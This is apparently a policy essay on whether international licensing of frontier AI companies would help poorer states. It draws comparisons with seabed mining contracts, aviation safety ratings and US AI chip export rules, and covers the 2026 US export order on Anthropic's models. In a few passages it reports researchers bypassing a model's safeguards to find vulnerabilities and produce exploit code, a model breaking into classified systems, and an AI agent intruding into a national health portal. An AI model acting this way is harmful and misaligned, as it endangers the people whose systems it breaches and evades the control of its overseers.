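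In July the Chamber ordered the Authority to give both companies enough information about the inquiry to answer it properly and within a reasonable time. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) presents this as confirmation of its subsidiaries' rights. But the orders were provisional. By the company's own account, the judges found those rights only "plausible", and they had not yet decided whether NORI and TOML broke their contracts.

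NORI's contract was due to expire on 21 July. The Council met that month, extended the contract and again delayed the mining rules, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The 1994 Agreement obliges the Council to grant an extension if a contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if mining would not yet be profitable. Seven other contractors had also asked for extensions, and NORI complained that the Authority had treated it differently from them. Greenpeace, quoted in Ekolist.cz's *Greenpeace*, accused the Authority of rewarding a company that was openly bypassing it.

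In the summer of 2026, one corporate group was asking the US government for permission to mine an area that overlapped the two sites where the Authority had given it exclusive rights. The group had also persuaded an international court to restrain the Authority's inquiry into the matter.

### Access for poorer states

Reserved areas helped poorer countries, because without them the research agencies of the industrial powers would probably have taken the best of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. But a Chinese state company and a Singaporean one hold two of the seven reserved contracts, and neither country needs the help.

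Kiribati's contractor, Marawa, keeps its exclusive right under a reserved contract until 2030 but can do very little with it without a partner. In March 2025 Marawa told the Authority that its services agreement with DeepGreen had ended. It then asked to suspend its obligations until it found a new partner, and in December it was still looking.

A similar reservation in an AI treaty might set aside some frontier licences for companies from countries without a developer. The likely applicants would be subsidiaries of OpenAI or Alibaba, registered in whichever country offered the easiest terms. The sponsoring country might earn some money, but it would not gain AI engineers or a say in what the parent company built. To prevent this, the treaty would have to define control by who owns a company and makes its decisions, and then many poor countries would have no eligible applicant.

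Dependence also weakens supervision, because Nauru must police NORI while hoping for income from it. In mid-2025 the company revised its agreements with Nauru and Tonga and said that both would still benefit if it mined under an American permit. After the Council's July decision, PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reported that Nauru's government supported fair governance of the seabed. A sponsor in Nauru's position has little reason to ask whether its contractor's parent is undermining the convention.

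### A company with another licensor to go to

The Metals Company turned to the US government after waiting years for mining rules that the Authority had not adopted. It retained the experience it had gained at the site during the 14 years when the Authority excluded competitors. An AI company that left a licensing scheme would retain more, because its trained models would still work.

Mining outside the convention still carries legal risks. Members of the convention may not recognise a claim to minerals taken this way, and Legal 500 warns that companies mining under an American permit could face legal trouble through other countries' domestic laws. The Metals Company also depends on other firms, including Allseas, a Swiss-based offshore contractor whose ship is to collect the nodules. Switzerland has joined the convention, and Article 139 makes each member responsible for ensuring that its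 companies' activities in the Area comply with it. If governments enforced this duty, The Metals Company might have a permit but no ship. So far, no government is known to have stopped one of the company's partners.

The Authority's defenders can fairly argue that the case doesn't prove international licensing fails. The United States never joined, so its permits show the problem with leaving a country outside the convention, not a flaw in the contracts. No member has issued its own licence for the Area, and at the Authority's meetings nearly all of them, including those with contracts, have insisted that only the Authority may do so. Nobody has begun commercial mining there under either system. Greenpeace counted 46 states in favour of a moratorium in 2026, and those states see the unfinished rules as a success, since the Authority has kept the seabed closed to miners while scientists study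 the damage mining might do. Defenders can also note that the July orders protected contractors from arbitrary treatment, which companies would want from any regulator that could cancel their licences.

That reply is mostly right about the seabed. The Authority can manage without the United States because no American company holds any of its 31 contracts, which all belong to applicants from Asia, Europe, the Pacific and the Caribbean. An AI licensing body without the United States would lack five of the nine leading developers from the start.

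## Ranking countries or ranking companies in air safety and AI chip exports

A government that controls something foreign countries or companies need can rank them without a treaty. The United States and the European Union (EU) each decide which foreign airlines may use their airports, and the United States decides who may buy the advanced chips that American companies design. Officials have ranked both countries and companies in each field.

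### American ratings of aviation authorities

An airline gets its safety certificate from the aviation authority of its own country. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, other countries normally accept that certificate if the authority meets the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, therefore checks the authority. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the regulator assesses "a country's ability, not the ability of individual air carriers" to follow the standards.

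FAA assessors look at eight things: the country's aviation law, its detailed regulations, the structure of its aviation authority, the staff's qualifications, the technical guidance they use, how the authority licenses airlines, how it monitors them afterwards, and whether it resolves the safety problems it finds. The FAA puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and countries that fall short in Category 2. It had a third category until 2000, when it merged the bottom two.

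Airlines from a Category 1 country can add American routes and enter codeshares, in which an American airline sells seats on a foreign partner's flight under its own flight number. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American flights but can't start new ones. A downgrade to Category 2 restricts every airline in the country at once, whatever the airline's own safety record.

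From 2008 until the FAA restored the country's Category 1 rating in 2012, Israel's airlines could maintain their American services but not add to them, as International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel's aviation safety rating to Category 1* reported. El Al, the largest of them, had flown to New York for decades. It could not have escaped the freeze by proving that its own aircraft and crews were safe, because the FAA's finding concerned the Israeli regulator.

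Costa Rica had held the FAA's Category 1 safety rating since 1996 when the agency reassessed it in October 2018. It lost the rating in 2019, and the Flight Safety Foundation reported that its airlines could keep their existing US flights but not add new ones. Mexican airlines faced the same freeze from 2021 to 2023, while US airlines could still add flights between the US and Mexico.

This method is practical because the FAA has to assess only one authority per country. It also addresses the risk that an airline that is safe today may not stay safe without competent supervision. The freeze gives airlines a reason to press their government for better regulation, and certification of states is supposed to work the same way for AI. But an airline with little political influence can only wait for its government to act.

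The FAA has also changed how much warning it gives countries before a downgrade. In 2022 it introduced informal talks that let a country at risk fix the problems first. It suspended that policy in August 2024, citing confusion among those involved, and proposed to drop the talks, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program*.

### The European list of airlines and countries

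The EU's Air Safety List, which dates from 2006, can ban a single airline, part of an airline's fleet, or every airline that a country certifies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, updates the list when it considers this necessary or when a member state asks. It is advised by a committee of the member states' aviation experts, which normally meets two or three times a year and has a faster procedure for emergencies, according to the Commission's *EU Air Safety List*. The committee judges airlines and aviation authorities mainly by ICAO's standards. Its advice for the June 2026 update was unanimous.

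After that update, the list banned 154 airlines. Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* reports that 126 of them came from 16 countries whose authorities supervise safety inadequately, which leaves 28 listed for other reasons. So although the EU can judge airlines individually, about four in five of the banned airlines are listed because of the country that certified them. The Commission may not know the details of every airline covered by a whole-country ban.

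In December 2024 the European Commission banned Air Tanzania after the EU's aviation safety agency raised concerns about it. The agency had also refused the airline a Third Country Operator authorisation, according to AviTrader's *European Commission updates EU air safety list, banns Air Tanzania within EU* (2024). Every foreign airline needs this authorisation to fly commercially to the EU, so it is in effect a company licence. In June 2025 the Commission extended the ban from Air Tanzania to all Tanzanian airlines.

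The EU banned every Indonesian airline in 2007. Two years later it readmitted Garuda Indonesia, the national carrier, and three smaller companies, but it did not clear the last of the others until 2018. The FAA's two categories don't allow such exceptions for individual airlines.

The EU can also approve only some of an airline's aircraft. Iran Air may fly only selected types into the EU, and North Korea's Air Koryo may fly only a few approved planes, according to Euro Weekly News' *Which airlines you should not fly with in 2026, according to EU* (2026).

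In June 2026, the EU lifted its ban on all Kyrgyz airlines after 20 years. Before the decision, Kyrgyzstan's aviation authority suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven active, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria*. In the same update, the EU banned Air Express Algeria but no other Algerian airline.

The Commission published a survey with the update. Seven in ten Europeans considered the list effective, and 75 per cent trusted the EU to update it on safety grounds without political or economic influence. Only 12 per cent checked it before flying, but only 8 per cent said they would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline (the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026)). These answers suggest that a ban does serious commercial damage to an airline. They are weak evidence about whether the list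 is fair, because the respondents were Europeans, who lose little when a Congolese or Nepalese airline stays on it. An opinion survey also cannot establish whether the bans have prevented accidents.

### Three tiers of country for AI chips

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then made exceptions according to three tiers of country:

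- **Top tier:** 18 destinations with almost unrestricted access, which JD Supra lists as Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- **Middle tier:** most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with a limited supply.
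- **Bottom tier:** China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo, with no access.

BIS measured the supply in total processing performance (TPP), a score for a chip's computing speed. Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI. A government could double its quota by giving Washington certain assurances.

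The quota depended on the buyer's location, and full top-tier freedom also depended on who owned the buyer. The German branch of an Indian company, for example, did not qualify for the top-tier exception. Companies that did qualify had to promise not to rent out the chips to train the largest controlled models for companies based outside the 18 destinations, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

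Some close allies were in the middle tier. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, predicted in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that Poland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, would feel slighted, "and bitterly so".

### The separate status for companies

The rule also created two kinds of approved company, called validated end users. Their purchases did not count towards national quotas, so a country could host far more computing power than its quota allowed if approved companies chose to build there.

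| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Universal status | Companies based in the top tier | At most 25% of the company's AI computing power outside the top tier, and at most 7% in any one country there; American companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States |
| National status | Companies based anywhere except the bottom tier | The equivalent of 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years |
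| Country quota | Other buyers in a middle-tier country | The equivalent of 50,000 GPUs between them, or 100,000 if the government gave the assurances |
| Small orders | A single buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 GPUs |

A company with universal status could build data centres in middle-tier countries without a new licence for each shipment. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the status as "global and enduring" and said it would keep frontier training in the United States. National status required the same security measures but did not have worldwide reach. Hughes Hubbard & Reed, a law firm, told clients based in the middle tier that they would be at a significant disadvantage without it.

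Location caps applied to the combined computing power of a company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so a parent could not avoid them by opening a new firm. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* quotes the 25 and 7 per cent caps and criticises the approval criteria as unclear. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports the 50 per cent requirement for American companies, citing CSIS.

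Suppose Calder, the imaginary San Francisco developer with data centres in the Emirates, owns the equivalent of 1 million advanced GPUs and has universal status.

1. It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States.
2. It must keep at least 750,000 in the top tier as a whole, including those in the United States, so it can put at most 250,000 elsewhere.
3. It can put at most 70,000 in the Emirates.
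4. To use its full allowance of 250,000, it needs sites in at least four middle-tier countries, because three could take only 210,000.

If all of Calder's chips were in the Emirates, as its business plan assumed, it would have to move 930,000 of them. Once at its Emirati limit, Calder would have to add 93 GPUs elsewhere for every 7 it added there, so an Emirati site with 140,000 GPUs would require 2 million worldwide.

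The Emirates would still gain from the arrangement. Calder's 70,000 GPUs would exceed the country's whole basic quota, and four more companies of the same size could bring the total to 350,000.

The percentages made universal status valuable mainly to very large companies. To put 50,000 GPUs in one middle-tier country, a company would have needed more than 714,000 in total, so probably only the largest American cloud and AI companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, would have benefited in practice. A French start-up with 20,000 GPUs could also have applied, but its 7 per cent share would have been 1,400, fewer than one buyer could already import in a year under the small-order exception.

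National status allowed up to 320,000 GPUs, over four times what Calder could put in one country. But at the price Scher gives for Nvidia's H100, that many chips would cost between $8 billion and $12 billion, not counting data centres or power connections. A few companies in the Gulf or India might have been able to afford that, but most middle-tier countries had no company that could. Any applicant would also have needed Washington's approval.

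### Withdrawal and what replaced it

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It kept the older controls, which required licences for most of the Middle East, for China, and for companies anywhere with a Chinese parent, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. India and Poland went back to buying most chips without a licence or a quota.

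The Commerce Department later called the Diffusion Rule "burdensome" and denied reports that it planned to bring it back, but it still used licences to bargain. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, licences for Nvidia and the chip maker Cerebras to supply the Emirates required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on AI at home. That condition was unrelated to how safely an Emirati company handles its chips.

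In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into a group of countries that it generally reserves for close allies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) nonetheless maintained the licence requirement for advanced AI chips going there, except for approved recipients:

- **Emirati government agencies**, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
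- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- **Two Emirati companies:** the AI group G42 and Core42.

Anthropic is the only one of the five leading American developers not on the list. Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process undefined and warns that some private Emirati firms may gain little until they complete it.

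On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including the status for approved data-centre companies. Its replacement is an interim final rule, which takes effect while officials are still accepting comments, here until 18 January 2027. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries where shipments of advanced GPUs now need a licence, five more than before. BIS added the five because it saw a higher than normal risk that buyers there would pass chips on to others.

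| Recipient | Licence for advanced AI chips at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| A company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo | Required |
| Anyone in the roughly 40 countries under the older controls | Required |
| Anyone in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Required, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States |
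| Anyone in the Emirates | Required, with approval presumed in most cases; not required for approved recipients |
| A data centre anywhere that rents more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or embargoed countries | Required |
| Most other recipients | Not required |

The threshold for data centres is low, since 12 million TPP is about 760 high-end GPUs at the Diffusion Rule's conversion rate. BIS adds up the computing power of linked sites, so an operator can't escape the rule by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. The supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are, and if the operator won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew a licence was necessary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer training models on behalf of a Chinese company. Operators already renting out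 enough computing power to meet the threshold had 90 days to get a licence.

Controls on sales to China itself have also loosened for some chips. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export chips roughly as powerful as the Nvidia H200 from the United States to China case by case, according to the Compute Law Blog. It previously presumed it would deny these applications, and it still does for faster chips.

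The November rule ranks chip designers as well as buyers. Factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight point out that a designer based in Israel can't be authorized, and it will have trouble immediately unless it already has approved status. The rule treats an Israeli company differently from a Dutch competitor because of where they are based, even if their designs are equally secure.

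### What company status changed for the middle tier

The Diffusion Rule's universal status would have brought more computing power to middle-tier countries but given their governments little control over it. The host country might have gained construction work, tax revenue and faster access for local customers. An American company would have owned the chips and could have decided whom to serve, within limits set by the US government. If Calder had closed its Emirati site, the Emirates' quota would not have grown.

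National status was more valuable because a local company could have owned the chips itself. The November 2026 rule gives middle-tier companies no general equivalent. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an American cloud company can now import advanced GPUs into Malaysia without a licence if it reports every month. A Malaysian company still needs a licence. American courts and regulators can reach the American company more easily, and officials might defend the difference on that basis, but a company's nationality is only a rough guide to whether it will divert chips.

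Malaysia can improve its companies' chances of approval. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how effective the destination's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The FAA reasons similarly about airlines and their regulators. But a country that wants Category 1 can work through eight published elements based on standards that ICAO's members have agreed on. BIS has no comparable international standard to apply, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

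The Emirates rose in Washington's ranking partly for reasons that an ordinary middle-tier country could not copy. The Federal Register notice mentions the country's controls on sensitive goods, but also its military cooperation with the United States and more than $1 trillion of investment there.

Even then, its two approved AI companies received only a temporary place on the list. G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become American companies. If they don't, they will have to apply to the US government to keep their access.

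## Whether company licences narrow the gap between haves and have-nots

The Emirati companies G42 and Core42 rose above their country's place in Washington's ranking because American officials approved them by name. A treaty that licensed companies could offer the same chance everywhere under agreed rules, and its supporters can argue that this would ease the kind of quarrel the NPT caused. Their argument needs five premises:

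1. States resent the NPT because it fixes a privileged class by law.
2. Any company that meets published criteria can get a licence.
3. So the treaty bars no state.
4. Companies from states without a frontier developer could qualify in practice.
5. The benefits of a licensed company's work reach people in other countries.

Licensing criteria open to any company would give states formal equality, since the same rules would apply to all of them regardless of their resources. States would have substantive equality, a comparable chance to use what the rules allow, only if companies from poorer or smaller countries could actually get licences. If those companies cannot, supporters can still hope that people everywhere will share in what the licensed companies make.

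### Rules that bar no state

The NPT's fixed classes cause resentment, as India's long campaign against them showed. The have-nots also complain that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their promise to disarm. An AI treaty could provoke a similar complaint even without legal classes if countries without a frontier developer accepted limits and got little in return.

Governments can also resent a gap that no treaty created. In *The Compute Hierarchy*, Ereli (2026) argues that AI inequality used to be about who could use the technology and is now about who can produce it. He sorts countries into three tiers by the computing power they control, not by any law.

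Unequal production doesn't always cause conflict. Only a few countries have a company that builds large airliners, and most governments accept this because their airlines can buy the aircraft. Iran has more reason to object, since American sanctions have kept it from buying new Western airliners for most of the period since 1979. A licensing treaty might likewise survive even if a few countries had most of the companies, as long as other countries could rely on buying their products.

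Open criteria would still be better than a fixed list. xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the French developer Mistral all started in 2023. A treaty with a cut-off date like the NPT's, licensing only companies that had a frontier model before 1 January 2023, would have permanently excluded all four.

Criteria that are open to every company can still favour those that already have licences. Trager and colleagues' example of a company licence would require a developer to show a record of following the rules, which a newcomer would not have. A regulator can count chips, but it must use judgement to decide whether a developer's security is good enough, and a government that wanted to keep out a rival could refuse it a licence on security grounds. If the treaty also limited the number of licences, the regulator would have to turn away companies that met every requirement.

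The treaty wouldn't control access to the equipment developers need. If a Brazilian-owned company qualified for a licence, a supplier would still need the US government's permission to send it advanced chips under the American rule of November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US government could therefore stop the company from using its licence, even though the treaty would not bar Brazil.

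A complete ban would avoid this difference between what the rules allow and what countries can do. In June 2026, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI renewed his call in the magazine Persuasion for an international ban on superintelligence, arguing that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower any government's security forces. Such a ban would not change the inequality in less powerful AI.

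### The price of qualifying

Most of the computers that can train a frontier model are in the United States and China. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 per cent. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives almost the same split for March 2025, and adds that a machine's location doesn't determine who owns it or may use it.

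A company in Nairobi can rent processors in Virginia, but probably from one of a few American firms. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Global AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

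The computing used to train frontier models is even more concentrated. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database of models up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. He divides each model equally among its developers' countries. The database covers only models that Epoch AI judged notable, so a large secret project would not appear.

New data centres will do little to narrow the gap for the poorest countries. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) estimates that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region will host over 90 per cent of the AI computing capacity that leading firms are planning. Africa has more than 140 large commercial data centres, most of them in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, but few of the specialised chips that training requires. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence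 Divide in Africa* (2026) also describes daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa, which discourage large technology companies from building there.

Training a frontier model of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, and a 2024 estimate, which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) repeats, put the cost of a run at $1 billion by 2027. That estimate covers only the share of the machines' working life that a run uses, so buying the machines costs several times more. According to Chatham House, Sam Altman of OpenAI has projected that a future run could require $100 billion in capital, though his figure should be treated with caution because he raises money from investors for such runs.

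India is a good test because it has a large software industry and a government that wants its own models. In 2024 it approved about $1.2 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. One training run at the price forecast for 2027 would use most of that. Experts quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* said that India would need tens of billions of dollars to match the computing power of the leading laboratories, some of which have access to more than a million advanced GPUs.

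Most companies would therefore lack the money to reach the point where a regulator could stop them. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, a company that spent less than $1 billion a year would not need a licence, so open criteria would neither help nor hinder it.

Cheaper training could narrow the gap. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several benchmarks after its makers selected and cleaned the training data more carefully. That is encouraging for a small developer in Bangalore or São Paulo, but the leading companies can use the same methods on much larger machines. A cheap model that matches last year's best may therefore still be well behind the current best.

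The number of countries that would host a licensee depends on how far down the ranking of developers the licences go. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, describes Mistral in France and G42 in the Emirates as second-rate model providers. Adding their home states to the United States and China gives a plausible list for a treaty's early years. A more generous list would also include these five:

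- **Britain**, where Google DeepMind is based.
- **Canada**, home of the developer Cohere.
- **India**, home of the developer Sarvam AI.
- **Saudi Arabia and South Korea**, where companies have announced very large computing clusters.

| Privileged or licensed group | Number of states | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon states under the NPT | 5 of 191 parties | 2.6% |
| Home states of the nine leading AI developers | 2 of 193 UN members | 1.0% |
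| Adding France and the Emirates | 4 of 193 | 2.1% |
| The generous list | 9 of 193 | 4.7% |

On the plausible list, the share of states with a licensed company would be slightly smaller than the share of NPT parties with nuclear-weapon status. The NPT total includes North Korea, whose 2003 withdrawal the other parties have never formally settled. Even the generous list would leave 184 countries without a licensee, including every country in Africa and Latin America.

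Unlike the NPT's list of nuclear-weapon states, the list of licensees' home states could grow without a treaty amendment. India cannot join the NPT's list, but the Indian company Sarvam could apply for an AI licence as soon as it could pay for the training. This would help a country with a realistic prospect of catching up, but would do very little for a country like Malawi.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

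For most countries, then, the value of a licensing treaty depends on whether they can use what foreign companies build. In ordinary times they can, because the companies want customers everywhere. Shortly before the events of June, Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models to 50,000 employees of Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT services company, in 56 countries. The US government has also declared a commitment to the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

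On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme.

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before exporting either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter applied the requirement "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had no reliable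 way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Listed American organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| 30 June | The public again, from the next day | A set of American organisations, with Anthropic and the government still discussing foreign partners |

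Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick feared military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and had used the model to find software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that every model it had tested, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Lutnick's letter gave no technical details to check it against.

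There were grounds for the worry about such models. In his Persuasion article, Miotti quoted General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, as confirming that an earlier Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

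It was also unclear whether the department had the power to do this. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user receives only answers, not the model's parameters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with cloud computing, which officials had classed as a service outside the export rules. Mayer Brown cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. The department could answer that access is worth controlling because a foreign laboratory can put millions of questions to a model and train its own on the replies, a method called distillation.

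Members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether officials had carried out the consultation and public notice that the law requires before they control an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. A week later Lutnick withdrew the order, citing a new evaluation of the risks in a post quoted by Fox Business (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

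Supporters of company licences can fairly call this interruption short. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) puts it at 18 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, Americans also lost access to the two new models, and foreigners got Fable 5 back on the same day as everyone else.

How the order ended is more troubling for other countries. Access to Mythos 5 returned first to a government-approved list of major American firms and agencies, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). In its post of 30 June, Anthropic promised American officials early access to future models, quick reports on ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government testing. It made no such promises there to any other government. India and the other countries that had lost access could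 only ask Washington or the company to restore it.

OpenAI was also affected. At the US government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports both this request and the end of the Anthropic order.

The June order was a licensing requirement for a company. The American government alone decided when Anthropic needed permission and what it had to do to get it. If a treaty left licensing to national governments, the American government would still license Anthropic and could cut off foreign users again unless the treaty prevented it. It would be most likely to restrict the most capable models and leave older ones on sale. People elsewhere would probably still benefit, but often from the second-best model and with no assurance that they could keep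 using it.

### What people in the Global South have asked for

The loss of Mythos 5 affected India most directly, because a group of Indian companies and government agencies had recently received access to a Mythos model to test it for cybersecurity. In *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026), a senior official said the Indian government would raise the matter through diplomatic channels. Rakshit Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government had also begun planning domestically controlled AI infrastructure to limit the damage from future restrictions.

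Indian founder Pratyush Kumar, chief executive of Sarvam AI, warned users not to "confuse access with ownership" and wants more countries to be able to run and improve AI systems themselves. But Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, did not want his government to spend tens of billions of dollars on catching up. In posts collected in The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026), he urged Indian organisations to adopt smaller models instead, including Chinese open-source ones.

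Vembu's advice points to a difficulty for licensing. An open-weight model that an Indian company has downloaded keeps working whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Many people who worry about dangerous AI want regulators to bar developers from releasing the weights of their strongest models. If a treaty's licences banned such releases, countries without a frontier developer would be safer from misuse, but they would lose the only access to those models that a foreign government cannot switch off.

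*Will AI tear down the wall or build another?*, a Pakistani commentary in The Express Tribune, describes the same dependence, warning that American technology can come with export controls and Chinese technology with political dependence. It cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 17 per cent of the world's people but produce 87 per cent of notable AI models and host 77 per cent of the capacity in shared commercial data centres. Low-income countries host less than 0.1 per cent of that capacity.

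James Görgen, a Brazilian writer on digital policy, is more concerned with who makes the rules. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) criticises the White House accord of September 2026 because the external auditors would report to each company's board and no public authority would receive their findings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been discussing a standards body of their own. Görgen objects that the rest of the world is absent from these meetings.

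In his main example, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts on its own, broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June. By his account, OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australia is a rich country and an American ally, but it had no say over the agent. A licensing treaty would spread the risks of frontier AI to every country, including those that have gained little from it.

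Governments have mostly asked for access, skills and a voice. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. A year later, in Rio de Janeiro, the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance with the UN at its centre. Neither text focuses on who may build the most capable systems. Chatham House finds that many governments in the Global South put access to infrastructure, data and computing power ahead of regulation, and that fear of losing access has made middle powers less keen on strict rules.

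Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends several ways for middle powers to gain more control, including specialising in a part of the supply chain that others need and aligning with one of the two AI superpowers, as the Emirates has done with the United States. A company licence would not help a government following either strategy unless the treaty attached further terms to it.

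### Conditions that might share the gains

The simplest licence condition would require each company to serve customers in every state party on the same terms. That would have bound Anthropic in June 2026 but not the Commerce Department, so the treaty would also have to stop home states from interfering. Governments seldom accept such a rule without an exception for national security, which was Lutnick's reason. An outside panel could review national security claims, but it would need to see secret evidence about what a model can do.

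Guaranteed access is more plausible for ordinary models, because a government would struggle to claim an emergency over them. Even then, it would help only people who can afford the service and get online. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* cites an estimate that 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have internet access.

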